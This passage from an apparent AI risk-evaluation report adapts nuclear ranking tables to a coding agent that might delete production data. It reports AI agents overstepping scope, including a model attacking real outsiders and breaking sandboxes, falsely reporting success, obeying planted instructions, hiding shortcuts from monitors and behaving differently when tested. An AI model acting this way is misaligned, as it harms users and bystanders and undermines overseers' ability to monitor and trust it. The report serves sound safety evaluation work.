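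The panel did not resolve its split over users who approve commands without reading them. Four panelists ranked this high because Anthropic's testers had missed commands that were plainly dangerous. Three ranked it low because they thought reading would seldom help. In Wang and colleagues' rebuild of the Replit incident, the tests share a database with the live site, so the ordinary command for running the tests also wipes the data. A careful developer would probably approve it. The two sides are thinking of different kinds of command, and nobody knows which kind the company's agent would propose more often. The facilitator therefore records the split along with a test, which is to show developers the prompts from harmful sessions, give them time to read, and count how many they stop.

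### From votes to a rate

The evaluation team checks the importance ranks with a rough calculation based on three estimates. In 2% of sessions, the agent can reach production and has some reason to delete or overwrite something there. The agent takes an unauthorized destructive step in 1% of those situations. In 30% of such cases, nobody stops the step or recovers the data.

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.6

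So 10,000 sessions contain 200 risky situations, 2 destructive steps and 0.6 permanent losses, which is within the tolerance. If the agent takes the destructive step in 5% of risky situations, the result changes to:

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 3

That is three times the tolerance. To meet the tolerance with the other two estimates unchanged, the agent can take the step in at most 1.67% of risky situations.

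The team has to use the same definition of a risky situation for the 2% of sessions in which one arises and the 1% of those in which the agent takes the destructive step. If the team counted only sessions in which production and test share a database, for example, the situation might arise in 0.1% of sessions, and the agent might take the destructive step in 20% of those. That would also give 2 destructive steps per 10,000 sessions. But multiplying the 2% by the 20% would give 40, because the two figures describe different situations.

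To compare the phenomena, the team divides the two destructive steps among their six possible causes and estimates how often each leads to a permanent loss.

| Cause | Steps per 10,000 sessions | Permanent | Losses per 10,000 sessions | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes production for a test copy | 0.80 | 30% | 0.24 | 40% |
| Misreads the scope of an instruction | 0.50 | 20% | 0.10 | 17% |
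| Forces past an error to finish | 0.30 | 40% | 0.12 | 20% |
| Loses an early instruction | 0.20 | 30% | 0.06 | 10% |
| Mishandles a path or link | 0.16 | 25% | 0.04 | 7% |
| Obeys text planted in a file | 0.04 | 100% | 0.04 | 7% |
| Total | 2.00 | 30% | 0.60 | |

The last cause is rare but always permanent in this estimate, because an attacker would try to destroy the backups as well.

The panel uses the same thresholds as for the invoice system, 25% for high importance and 5% for medium, and five of the six ranks fit. The exception is misread scope, which the panel ranked high although it causes only 17% of the losses. It does cause 25% of the destructive steps, so the panelists had probably judged it by its share of steps and forgotten that the company can often reverse the ones it causes. They vote again and rank two phenomena high and five medium.

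For the remaining phenomena, the team splits the 30% into two factors. It assumes that 60% of destructive steps get past the user and the automatic checks, and that the company cannot restore the data after half of those.

- Keeping other credentials out of the agent's reach would cut risky situations from 2% to 1.2% of sessions and losses by 40%. The high rank fits.
- Truthful reports would let the company restore more data, so that 40% of the unstopped steps would be permanent instead of 50%. Losses would fall by 20%, and the medium rank fits.
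- A 48-hour delay on every route for deleting data would reduce the 50% to 10% and losses by 80%, from 0.6 to 0.12. The panel had ranked the missing undo only medium. Most panelists study models, and they had assumed that backups would work. On a second vote, six choose high and one medium.
- For users who approve without reading, the calculation gives no single answer. The high voters expect careful reading to halve the share of steps that get through, while the low voters expect almost no change.

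These percentages overlap because one deletion may involve both a stray credential and no way to undo it. The calculation can show that a rank conflicts with the panelists' own estimates, as it did twice here, but it can't prove the rank wrong because the inputs are guesses.

### Why whole-system testing alone is costly

The team could instead run the complete agent in a realistic copy of the company until it had enough sessions to measure the rate directly. If the true rate is *r* per session, the chance of seeing no loss in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *r*)^*n*, or approximately *e*^(−*nr*). Setting this equal to 5% gives *nr* ≈ 3, so after *n* sessions without a loss, the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Wang and colleagues use a slightly different formula and get similar bounds, about 20% for 15 harmless sessions and 11% for 30.

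As with the invoices, a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 sessions without a loss, which is three years of the company's normal use. If one evaluator can prepare, run and check 300 realistic sessions a day, the sessions take 100 days, the team's entire budget.

Even then, a good system would usually fail. At the estimated rate of 0.6 losses per 10,000 sessions, the team should expect 1.8 losses in 30,000 sessions and would have only a 17% chance of seeing none. For an 80% chance of showing that such a system meets the tolerance, the team would need about 330,000 sessions and a plan that allows for some losses.

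The sessions must also be representative and independent. The 2,208 prompts that Ji and colleagues used come from only 69 families of tasks, so they vary much less than 2,208 unrelated prompts would. Wang and colleagues found that differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained 2%. Running one environment a thousand times therefore provides little evidence about other environments.

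Staged tests need far fewer trials. If the team starts every trial in a risky situation and counts every destructive step, about 2,000 trials give the same 80% chance of showing that the agent takes the step less than 1.67% of the time. Fewer trials are needed because the tests leave out the 98% of sessions with no risky situation and count steps that would have done no lasting damage. But the conclusion then depends on the estimates of 2% and 30%, which the team has to check separately.

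### Dividing 100 evaluator-days

The final ranks place each phenomenon in the grid, and the team divides its days accordingly.

| Importance and knowledge | Phenomenon | Work | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, low | Mistakes production for a test copy | 200 staged situations, ten runs each | 25 |
| High, low | Uses credentials from outside its task | Search for reachable credentials; trials with harmless decoys | 12 |
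| High, medium | User approves without reading | Trial with developers to settle the split | 8 |
| High, high | Has a route with no undo | Delete and restore a copy by every route | 5 |
| Medium, low | Forces past an error to finish | Exploratory test with broken repairs | 6 |
| Medium, low | Loses an early instruction | Exploratory test with long sessions | 5 |
| Medium, medium | Obeys text planted in a file | Small test with planted instructions | 3 |
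| Medium, medium | Misreads the scope of an instruction | Extra scoring of the staged runs | 2 |
| Medium, medium | Reports success falsely | Comparison of final messages with what happened | 1 |
| Medium, high | Mishandles a path or link | Review of existing results | 1 |
| | All together | Whole-system test | 12 |
| | | Reserve | 20 |
| | | **Total** | **100** |

The team picks the 200 staged situations from logs of the agent's read-only sessions, roughly in proportion to how often they occur. Most involve look-alike databases, but the set also includes the other causes so that it tests the 1% as a whole. Each situation has a matched control, an otherwise identical copy without the hazard. For the Replit incident, Wang and colleagues' control was a repository whose tests use a temporary database. Models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database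 and in none of the 15 control sessions. Without a control, an evaluator might blame the look-alike database for harm that the task itself would have caused.

Building the situations need not take long. Wang and colleagues had AI agents build theirs at $3.28 each, and a program checked the final state of the files and databases to determine whether harm had occurred. Most of the 25 days would go to checking that each situation is realistic. Ten runs in one environment are not fully independent, so the result will be less precise than one from 2,000 separate situations.

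At 300 sessions a day, the whole-system test covers 3,600 sessions. Even if it finds no loss, the upper bound on the loss rate is about 8 per 10,000 sessions, far above the tolerance. The test is meant to reveal interactions, such as a false report that leads a user to approve the next deletion.

### The release decision

Before any test has run, the head of engineering can see from the table that she should not grant write access as proposed. The estimate of 0.6 is within her tolerance, but two of the phenomena that most influence it rank low in knowledge, and a small error in the 1% would push the estimate past her tolerance.

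She can also see which safeguards to add. With a 48-hour delay on every deletion route, the expected rate stays at 0.6 even if the agent takes the destructive step in 5% of risky situations. If the company also keeps other credentials away from the agent, the rate wouldn't reach 1 until the agent took that step in almost 14% of risky situations. The agent must not be able to switch off the delay, because a single planted instruction could then get the agent to disable it.

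Permission prompts deserve less trust until the trial with developers is complete. An automatic check may do better, since Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with testers. But those commands were obviously dangerous, and a check that blocks them might still allow an ordinary test command that happens to wipe a live database.

The 1% is the assumption that most needs checking. The company can count risky situations in its logs, where 1,000 sessions should contain about 20. The 30% can rise only to 100%, which would bring the rate to 2 per 10,000, but the 1% could be wrong by a much larger factor. The models that Wang and colleagues tested caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions that contained the hazard. Two commercial products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, each caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, and all the harmful sessions were recreations of a single incident.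 The hazards in these tests all came from reported incidents, so they are probably more dangerous than the company's typical risky situation, and 1% may still be right. At 18%, though, the rate would be 10.8 per 10,000 as proposed and about 1.3 with both safeguards. The team should run the staged situations first, and the head of engineering should wait for the result before she grants write access, even with the safeguards.

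## Behaviors that change between models and between tests

The coding agent's table describes only one version of the agent. If the supplier replaces the model during the team's 100 days of tests, the head of engineering needs to know which ranks still hold.

### From one version to the next

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. It tested both in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

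A drop of that size can change a rank. The coding-agent panel gave high importance to credentials from outside the task because keeping them out of reach would cut losses by 40%. If a new version used them about 13 times less often, as in Anthropic's test, they would account for about 5% of the remaining losses, which is on the border between medium and low importance.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has compared eight recent models on a single test. It built the test after a July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5, while working on a cybersecurity exercise, tried to attack real people who had no part in it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated exercises with a permitted target. The researchers counted how often each model went as far as trying to deliver harmful code to an outsider.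 When a model stopped before that point, they read its written reasoning to see why.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
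| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at the bottom both have a rate of zero, but they should be treated differently. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because something blocked it, so it might go further in a system with fewer obstacles. A panel that records only the rate would rank both models the same. The reasons for stopping are only indicative, since many runs contained a mixture of them.

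The changes don't follow a trend that a panel could extrapolate. In another test, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7 apparently never did.

Even the version number may not identify the exact model that someone tested. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, tested an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations to September 23, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the finished model.

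### Suppliers and setups

Models on sale at the same time can differ as much as successive versions do. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer a question correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The company did not run all four models at the same effort setting, which may explain part of the difference.

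If the invoice system received 20 invoices a month with unreadable account numbers, and these rates carried over, it would guess about 12 of the numbers with GPT-6.2 Astra and about one with Gemini 4 Argon. A row for guessing in a table about "frontier models in fall 2026" would be right for some models and wrong for others.

A model's score also depends on the software around it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to figures from the test's makers that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, so which model looks stronger depends on the setup used. A panel that relies on the standard score may underestimate what an agent can do for a company that has tuned its own setup.

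A named system can also contain more than one model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Pogorelec reports that when these safeguards block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic answers it with Opus 4.8 instead. Blocks fell by about 55% from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 in early testing, so the update changed both the main model and how often another model replaces it. A company whose coding agent runs on Fable would also have to rank Opus 4.8's behavior, at least for tasks that resemble hacking.

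Asking a model about a behavior and giving it a task can also produce opposite results, so a questionnaire can falsely reassure an evaluator. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before the July attack and added facts showing that the attack's target was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But when they let it resume the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

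Differences between suppliers and setups are the easiest instability to handle. A table covers only the system in its specification, so the team just has to make sure the evidence comes from a similar setup.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a harder problem because it can make a model behave differently in a test than in real use, even when everything in the specification stays the same. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in AISI's testing before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. This figure doesn't measure how often the model believed it was being evaluated or acted on that possibility.

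Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and counts only the transcripts in which awareness of a test appears to shape a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) gives the figures as 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for hardly estimating how much the awareness changes behavior, or in which direction. A model could recognize every test and still behave the same way, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Its test results would then be as informative as those of a model that never noticed it was being tested.

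How often a model mentions being evaluated is a poor measure of how often it recognizes an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Similarly, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found less unprompted awareness in a preview of Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5. A team that counted only written remarks would have concluded that evaluation awareness was declining.

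Test awareness also makes the improvement in the table of eight models harder to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later Anthropic models, which rarely or never attacked, did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the fall in attacks comes from better alignment and how much from models recognizing the test.

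They also separate two kinds of awareness with opposite effects:

- A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may misbehave more than it would in real use, because it expects no real harm. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high.
- A model that believes someone is checking its alignment may misbehave less, so the zero for Opus 5.5 may be too low.

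Evaluation awareness lowers the knowledge level in a ranking exercise, because that level depends partly on whether test results predict deployment. Suppose a team runs 1,000 trials without a failure, but in 960 of them the model considers that it may be in an evaluation. From the other 40, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 7.5%. This bound also assumes that the 40 trials resemble ordinary work, but they may be just the short and easy ones.

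The team can directly measure how much testing changes a behavior by running the same task with and without cues that suggest a test, such as an artificial company name or a mention of grading. A large difference would justify a low knowledge level, even if the original rate was measured precisely. A small difference is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognized both versions as tests.

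### Pressure from training

Training can change the evidence for a behavior without reducing the behavior. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A panel that judged the behavior from written reasoning would have ranked it lower when it had become harder to detect.

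AISI has tracked this kind of change across models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor an AI agent are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that when researchers instructed recent models to leave a weak simulated sandbox, a monitor missed their attempts more often than those of earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused the instruction in 64% of runs.

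Together with the fall in Anthropic's figure from 39% to 3.1%, this means that a new model can be less inclined to cross a boundary but better at doing so unnoticed. The two facts belong in separate rows, because the improvement in behavior could hide the growth in capability if the panel combined them in one row called "leaves its sandbox".

Knowledge of an AI behavior can also decline. Nuclear engineers usually understand a phenomenon better after ten more years of experiments, so a panel seldom has reason to lower the phenomenon's knowledge rank. A panel ranking AI behaviors should expect to lower knowledge ranks, and should record which method of observation each rank depends on.

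### Phenomena nobody had listed

All these examples concern behaviors that someone already knew to look for. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported one that most lists would have missed. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of such questions, it gave answers like these about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

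In a comparison experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a class on security. The broad change in behavior did not appear. The apparent purpose of the code therefore mattered, though the researchers had no full explanation.

Partial explanations followed within months. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found patterns of internal activity that correspond to kinds of character, including a toxic one. Strengthening the toxic pattern produced the bad behavior, and further training on a few hundred harmless examples removed that behavior. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported a similar spread of bad behavior in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Telling the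 model during training that it was acceptable to cheat on those tasks prevented most of the spread.

If the coding-agent company fine-tuned the agent on its own flawed old code, this effect might change how the agent treats databases. None of the panel's ten phenomena covers that. Once somebody points it out, the panel can add a row, mark its importance "uncertain", and have the team run the staged situations before and after fine-tuning.

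Nuclear engineers have had similar surprises. Experiments in the early 1980s had shown fuel pellets breaking up inside rods that swelled during a simulated loss of coolant. In 2006, a rod of very heavily used fuel burst in a test at the Halden research reactor in Norway, and a large amount of fragmented fuel escaped. Fuel that leaves its rod can collect in places that are hard to cool. Raynaud reviewed the experiments for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Fuel Fragmentation, Relocation, and Dispersal During the Loss-of-Coolant Accident* (2012). The NRC's panel on the problem met from October 2023 to March 2024, more than 17 years after the Halden test.

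In both cases, an experiment revealed something that completeness checks would probably have missed. The AI researchers found a partial explanation much faster. But engineers can still use the fuel at Halden to predict how similar fuel will behave, while the AI results come from particular models and training methods, so each new model has to be checked again.

### Is the difference one of kind or of speed?

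Part of the difference is speed. The NRC's recent exercises took about two to eight months, while Anthropic released two successors to Mythos 5 in five months.

| NRC exercise | Duration | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium-coated cladding | April 2019 | June 2019 |
| New fuels in severe accidents | September 2020 to April 2021 | April 2021 |
| Fuel fragmentation | October 2023 to March 2024 | May 2024 |

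METR's page on Mythos 5 is dated June 9, 2026, and its page on Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1, twelve weeks later. Mythos 5.2 followed ten weeks after that, on November 9. A six-month exercise that began with the release of Mythos 5 would have ended in December with a table for a model two versions out of date.

The NRC spreads its work over months, with a literature review before the panel meets, but an AI panel need not take that long. The procedure suggested for the invoice system needs two weeks of reading, a few days of meetings, and two weeks for the write-up. It could finish in about five weeks if someone had already prepared the scenario and the evidence, which would leave five to seven weeks for tests before the next release.

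If utilities loaded a new type of fuel every ten weeks, nuclear panels would have much the same trouble with changes between versions. They would not have the trouble with changes between tests, because a fuel rod can't recognize a laboratory and behave differently there, and correcting one fault doesn't teach it to conceal another. Nuclear experiments do misrepresent real plants, but the same apparatus always produces the same distortion, so engineers can study it and allow for it. With an AI model, the distortion can grow as the model gets better at recognizing the test.

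Changes between versions, suppliers and setups are mostly a problem of speed, so a faster process can deal with them. Evaluation awareness and concealment under training pressure make the evidence doubtful, and repeating the votes more often would update the ranks without making that evidence more reliable.

### Keeping a table current

The simplest remedy is an expiry date. For a table about a Mythos model, ten weeks would be a reasonable limit at the 2026 pace of model releases. The date stops people from quoting old ranks, but it is arbitrary, because a supplier may release a new model the day after the panel votes. A company that can keep using a fixed version can rely on the ranks for longer, as long as the supplier doesn't change the safeguards around it.

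**Trigger events** tie the review to something that has happened. The list might include a new model version, a new permission, an incident, or a measurement that contradicts a rank. Organizations already respond to incidents in this way:

- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, where the company had previously said very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.
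- AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that it reassessed how it designs them, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before it resumed most of the work around the start of October.

Triggers work only if somebody notices the event. A behavior that appears only when the model does not detect that it is being tested may set off no trigger until it has caused harm.

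**Ranking only what changed** has a precedent in nuclear regulation. The NRC's *Phenomena Identification Ranking Tables for Accident Tolerant Fuel Designs* ranked new fuels beside conventional fuel and noted the differences. It found the most differences for steel-clad fuel, because that design replaces the usual cladding material entirely. The NRC also separated near-term designs, for which existing data and methods might apply with some modification, from longer-term designs that need substantially new data. An AI panel could likewise keep more of an old table after a minor model update than after a change of supplier.

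Two of the coding agent's ten phenomena, routes with no undo and users who approve without reading, depend little on the model. The panel could keep the ranks of those two and vote again on the other eight. Each of the eight needs an importance vote and a knowledge vote, so at 5 to 10 minutes for each answer with reasons, voting would take between 80 minutes and 2 hours 40 minutes.

Nobody can open a retrained model and see which behaviors have changed, the way engineers can see that the cladding is now steel, so the team needs a quick test of all eight behaviors. It can reuse the 200 staged situations. Repeating each one ten times would take about seven days at 300 sessions a day, compared with 25 days the first time.

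**Ranking classes of behavior** gives longer-lasting results. In AISI's test, all eight models often investigated outsiders, but rates of attempted delivery ranged from 0% to 60%, so the class "acts outside its permitted scope" would have stayed on the list through every release. However, a broad class doesn't tell a team which test to build, and it can hide a dangerous new behavior. It is probably best to rank classes once a year, for longer-term research, and specific behaviors with each version.

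**A standing panel** can meet within days of a trigger because its members are already recruited, bound by secrecy agreements and trained on the scales. But they may become attached to their earlier votes or too close to the developer. To limit this, the facilitator can ask for new private votes before showing the old table, and replace two of the seven members each year.

These remedies work best together. A standing panel would respond to triggers, vote only on rows that a quick test or a known change has put in doubt, and use the expiry date as a fallback. None of these remedies makes a test harder for the model to recognize.

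### Measuring stability with Kendall's tau

Whether ranks survive a release is a question that a sponsor can test. The panel ranks the phenomena for the old version and again for the new one, and the team calculates how well the two orders agree. Kendall's tau does this by comparing every pair of phenomena. If *C* pairs are in the same order both times and *D* pairs are reversed, then for a list of *n* phenomena without ties:

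τ = (*C* − *D*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for a complete reversal and about 0 for unrelated orders. As an example, we can compare the estimated order of importance of five causes of data loss from the coding-agent exercise with an invented order for the next version.

| Cause | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes production for a test copy | 1 | 2 |
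| Forces past an error to finish | 2 | 1 |
| Misreads the scope of an instruction | 3 | 3 |
| Loses an early instruction | 4 | 5 |
| Mishandles a path or link | 5 | 4 |

Five phenomena make ten pairs. The first two have swapped places, as have the last two, so eight pairs keep the same order. Tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. With such a short list, a random order would score at least 0.6 about 12% of the time, so 0.6 is weak evidence of stability. With 40 phenomena and no ties, a score above 0.3 would very rarely occur by chance.

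A table of high, medium and low ranks has many ties, so it needs a variant of Kendall's tau called tau-b. The coding-agent panel finished with four phenomena ranked high and six medium, so 24 of the 45 pairs have different ranks. The plain formula divides by all 45 pairs, so even an identical second table would score only 24/45, or 0.53. If one phenomenon falls to medium in the new version and another rises to high, 15 pairs keep their order, one is reversed, and the rest are tied in at least one table. Tau-b divides by the number of untied pairs, which is 24 in both tables, and gives (15 − 1)/24 = 0.58. If the two tables had different numbers of untied pairs, tau-b would divide by the square root of their product.

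Tau treats a swap at the top of the list like a swap at the bottom, so the team should also report how many priority phenomena remained priorities. It leaves out new phenomena, which have no earlier rank. It also doesn't measure the size of the effects. If a new version halved every rate, tau would be 1 and the test plan could stay the same, but the decision about write access might change.

The panel's own inconsistency will lower the score too. To measure that, a second panel can rank the old version from the same evidence. The two scores together show what to do next:

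| Two panels, same version | Same panel, old and new version | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Keep the table and wait for another trigger |
| High | Low | Rank again, if the team can use the result before the next release |
| Low | Low | Improve the definitions and evidence before anyone votes again |
| Low | High | Suspect that panelists are repeating their earlier votes |

The second row depends on time as well as agreement. The coding-agent plan takes 100 evaluator-days, or ten weeks for two people. If releases come ten weeks apart and each one changes the order, the two evaluators will finish testing the old priorities just as the next release makes those priorities obsolete.

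The sponsor should set the stopping rule before it sees any scores. For instance, it could stop repeating the exercise if, for two releases in a row, tau-b between versions stays below 0.2 and more than half of the priority phenomena change before the team has tested them. It could also stop if tau-b between two panels given the same evidence is still below 0.2 after a round of improving the definitions. In either case, the money would do more good if the team ran one fixed set of tests on every new version and spent the rest on safeguards that work with any model, such as the 48-hour delay on deletion.

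## What a ranking can support without a validated model

The sponsor can't tell how large the risk is from a ranking, even one that holds up over several releases. In reactor licensing, a system code calculates the outcome and analysts use the ranks to help decide how far to trust the result, but nobody has a comparable computer program for AI.

### What the ranks do in reactor licensing

US rules limit fuel cladding to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) after a reactor loses its coolant. An applicant calculates the peak temperature with a system code, then has to show that the true peak would very probably stay below the limit. Analysts use the ranks to decide which parts of the code to check against experiments and which uncertainties to carry through to the calculated temperature.

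For each dominant phenomenon, Hanson and colleagues consider uncertainty from the experimental data, the code's performance, differences in scale, and the reactor's state when the accident begins. Analysts combine these into a total uncertainty, which they can use to judge how much power the reactor can safely produce.

Suppose three independent phenomena make the peak temperature uncertain by 60°C, 30°C and 10°C. If their effects add up, the combined uncertainty is √(60² + 30² + 10²), or about 68°C. Leaving out the smallest because it ranked low reduces this to about 67°C, a change of about 1°C. A skeptic can check this by running the code with more extreme values for that phenomenon.

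Several things make such a check meaningful. The code's equations express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Correlations measured in experiments provide quantities these laws don't determine, such as how fast a hot surface transfers heat to steam. Analysts use scaling arguments to establish when a result from a small test facility applies to a full-size reactor. They also fix the code version at the start, so the program they check is the one that produces the licensing result.

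The Savannah River group chose its figure of merit with such checks in mind. For the first phase of the accident, it considered limiting the fuel's surface temperature, which would have allowed the reactor to run at higher power. It doubted there would be enough experimental data to calculate the uncertainty, so it instead chose the point at which significant steam voids form. This criterion was possibly stricter than necessary, but the data for it existed or soon would.

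### No calculation from behaviors to harm

No validated model exists for calculating an AI system's figure of merit from the ranked behaviors. In the coding-agent exercise, the team multiplied three estimates to get 0.6 permanent losses per 10,000 sessions. All three were guesses, and so was the assumption that six causes accounted for every loss. A seventh cause could go unnoticed, because database deletions have no equivalent of the energy balance that reveals an unknown source of heat in a reactor experiment.

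A low rank therefore remains an opinion until someone tests it directly. If the invoice panel ranks misread dates low, the team can change the dates on 1,000 test invoices and count the wrongful payments. That test checks only one rank for one version of the system. A reactor analyst, by contrast, can use the same simulation code to check the rank of any phenomenon the code includes.

Separate test results can't be added into a total either. Suppose the invoice system misreads 1% of smudged account numbers, obeys 2% of hidden instructions and saves a false note on 3% of working days. The first rate is per smudged number, the second per hidden instruction and the third per day. To combine them, the company would need to know how often smudges and hidden instructions occur, how many false notes lead to a wrong payment, and how often two problems affect the same payment, none of which the tests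 measure.

### Estimating harm from expert judgment

Some researchers are trying to build the missing calculation. The method that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 has six steps:

1. **Scenario:** choose a combination of attacker, target and type of attack.
2. **Parameters:** break the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is broken down further into the steps of the attack.
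3. **Baseline:** estimate each parameter for attackers with little or no AI, using statistics and past cases.
4. **Indicators:** choose a benchmark that is relevant to each parameter.
5. **Estimated uplift:** ask experts how each parameter would change if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. **Aggregation:** have a computer repeatedly draw values from the experts' ranges and multiply them, which gives a range for the annual damage.

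For example, 50 criminal groups that each make 20 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success, cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI raises both the attempts per group and the chance of success by half, to 30 and 3%, the damage more than doubles to $22.5 million.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. With the AI of October 2025, the estimated damage was above the baseline in seven of them. It was higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks they used. No single parameter explained the increase across the scenarios.

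In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. The estimates came from a language model simulating five cybersecurity experts, and its output included the argument that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But the researchers also found a statistical cause: the model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's.

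As a simplified example, suppose the baseline damage is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $100,000 to $10 million. The researchers' formula for the average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6, which gives $2.35 million. Now suppose the language model raises the most likely value to $1.1 million but narrows the range to between $500,000 and $2 million. The average drops to $1.15 million, about half the baseline figure, even though the model's estimate of the damage from a typical attack is higher.

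Human experts estimated the uplift for only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together enlarged these differences, and the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

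Much of the difficulty is in the fifth step, as the group's earlier study of hacking tasks and malware had shown. Murray and colleagues split the experts in that study into two groups, and for the fourth of the five tasks, one group's final estimates of the criminals' chance of success were 55% to 60%, while the other's was 33%.

Both groups had the same information about the task. The first group thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The second group thought that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of how a model would handle the messy work of developing malware. The researchers call this gap between a test result and its practical meaning the "inference gap", and doubt that more puzzles of the same kind would narrow it. They recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people perform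 a realistic task with and without AI.

In a ranking exercise, the panel could record this disagreement as a low knowledge rating on whether test results predict what happens in deployment, without turning it into a probability. Murray's method requires a number, so the disagreement affects the total.

### Thresholds expressed as probabilities

Developers' safety frameworks mostly describe their danger thresholds in words. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object to undefined terms such as "meaningful" and to cut-offs that treat a model as either safe or dangerous. They suggest using Bayesian networks to estimate how close a risk is to a threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which influence which and probabilities for each variable's possible states.

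A small network for phishing might have two variables, the quality of a message and whether it deceives its target. Suppose an AI model writes at an expert level 30% of the time, and that expert messages succeed 20% of the time and others 5%. The overall success rate is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 9.5%. If a new model always writes at an expert level, the rate rises to 20%, which would cross a threshold set at 15%. The network can also be used to infer a message's quality from its success. With the first model, 63% of successful messages would be expert ones.

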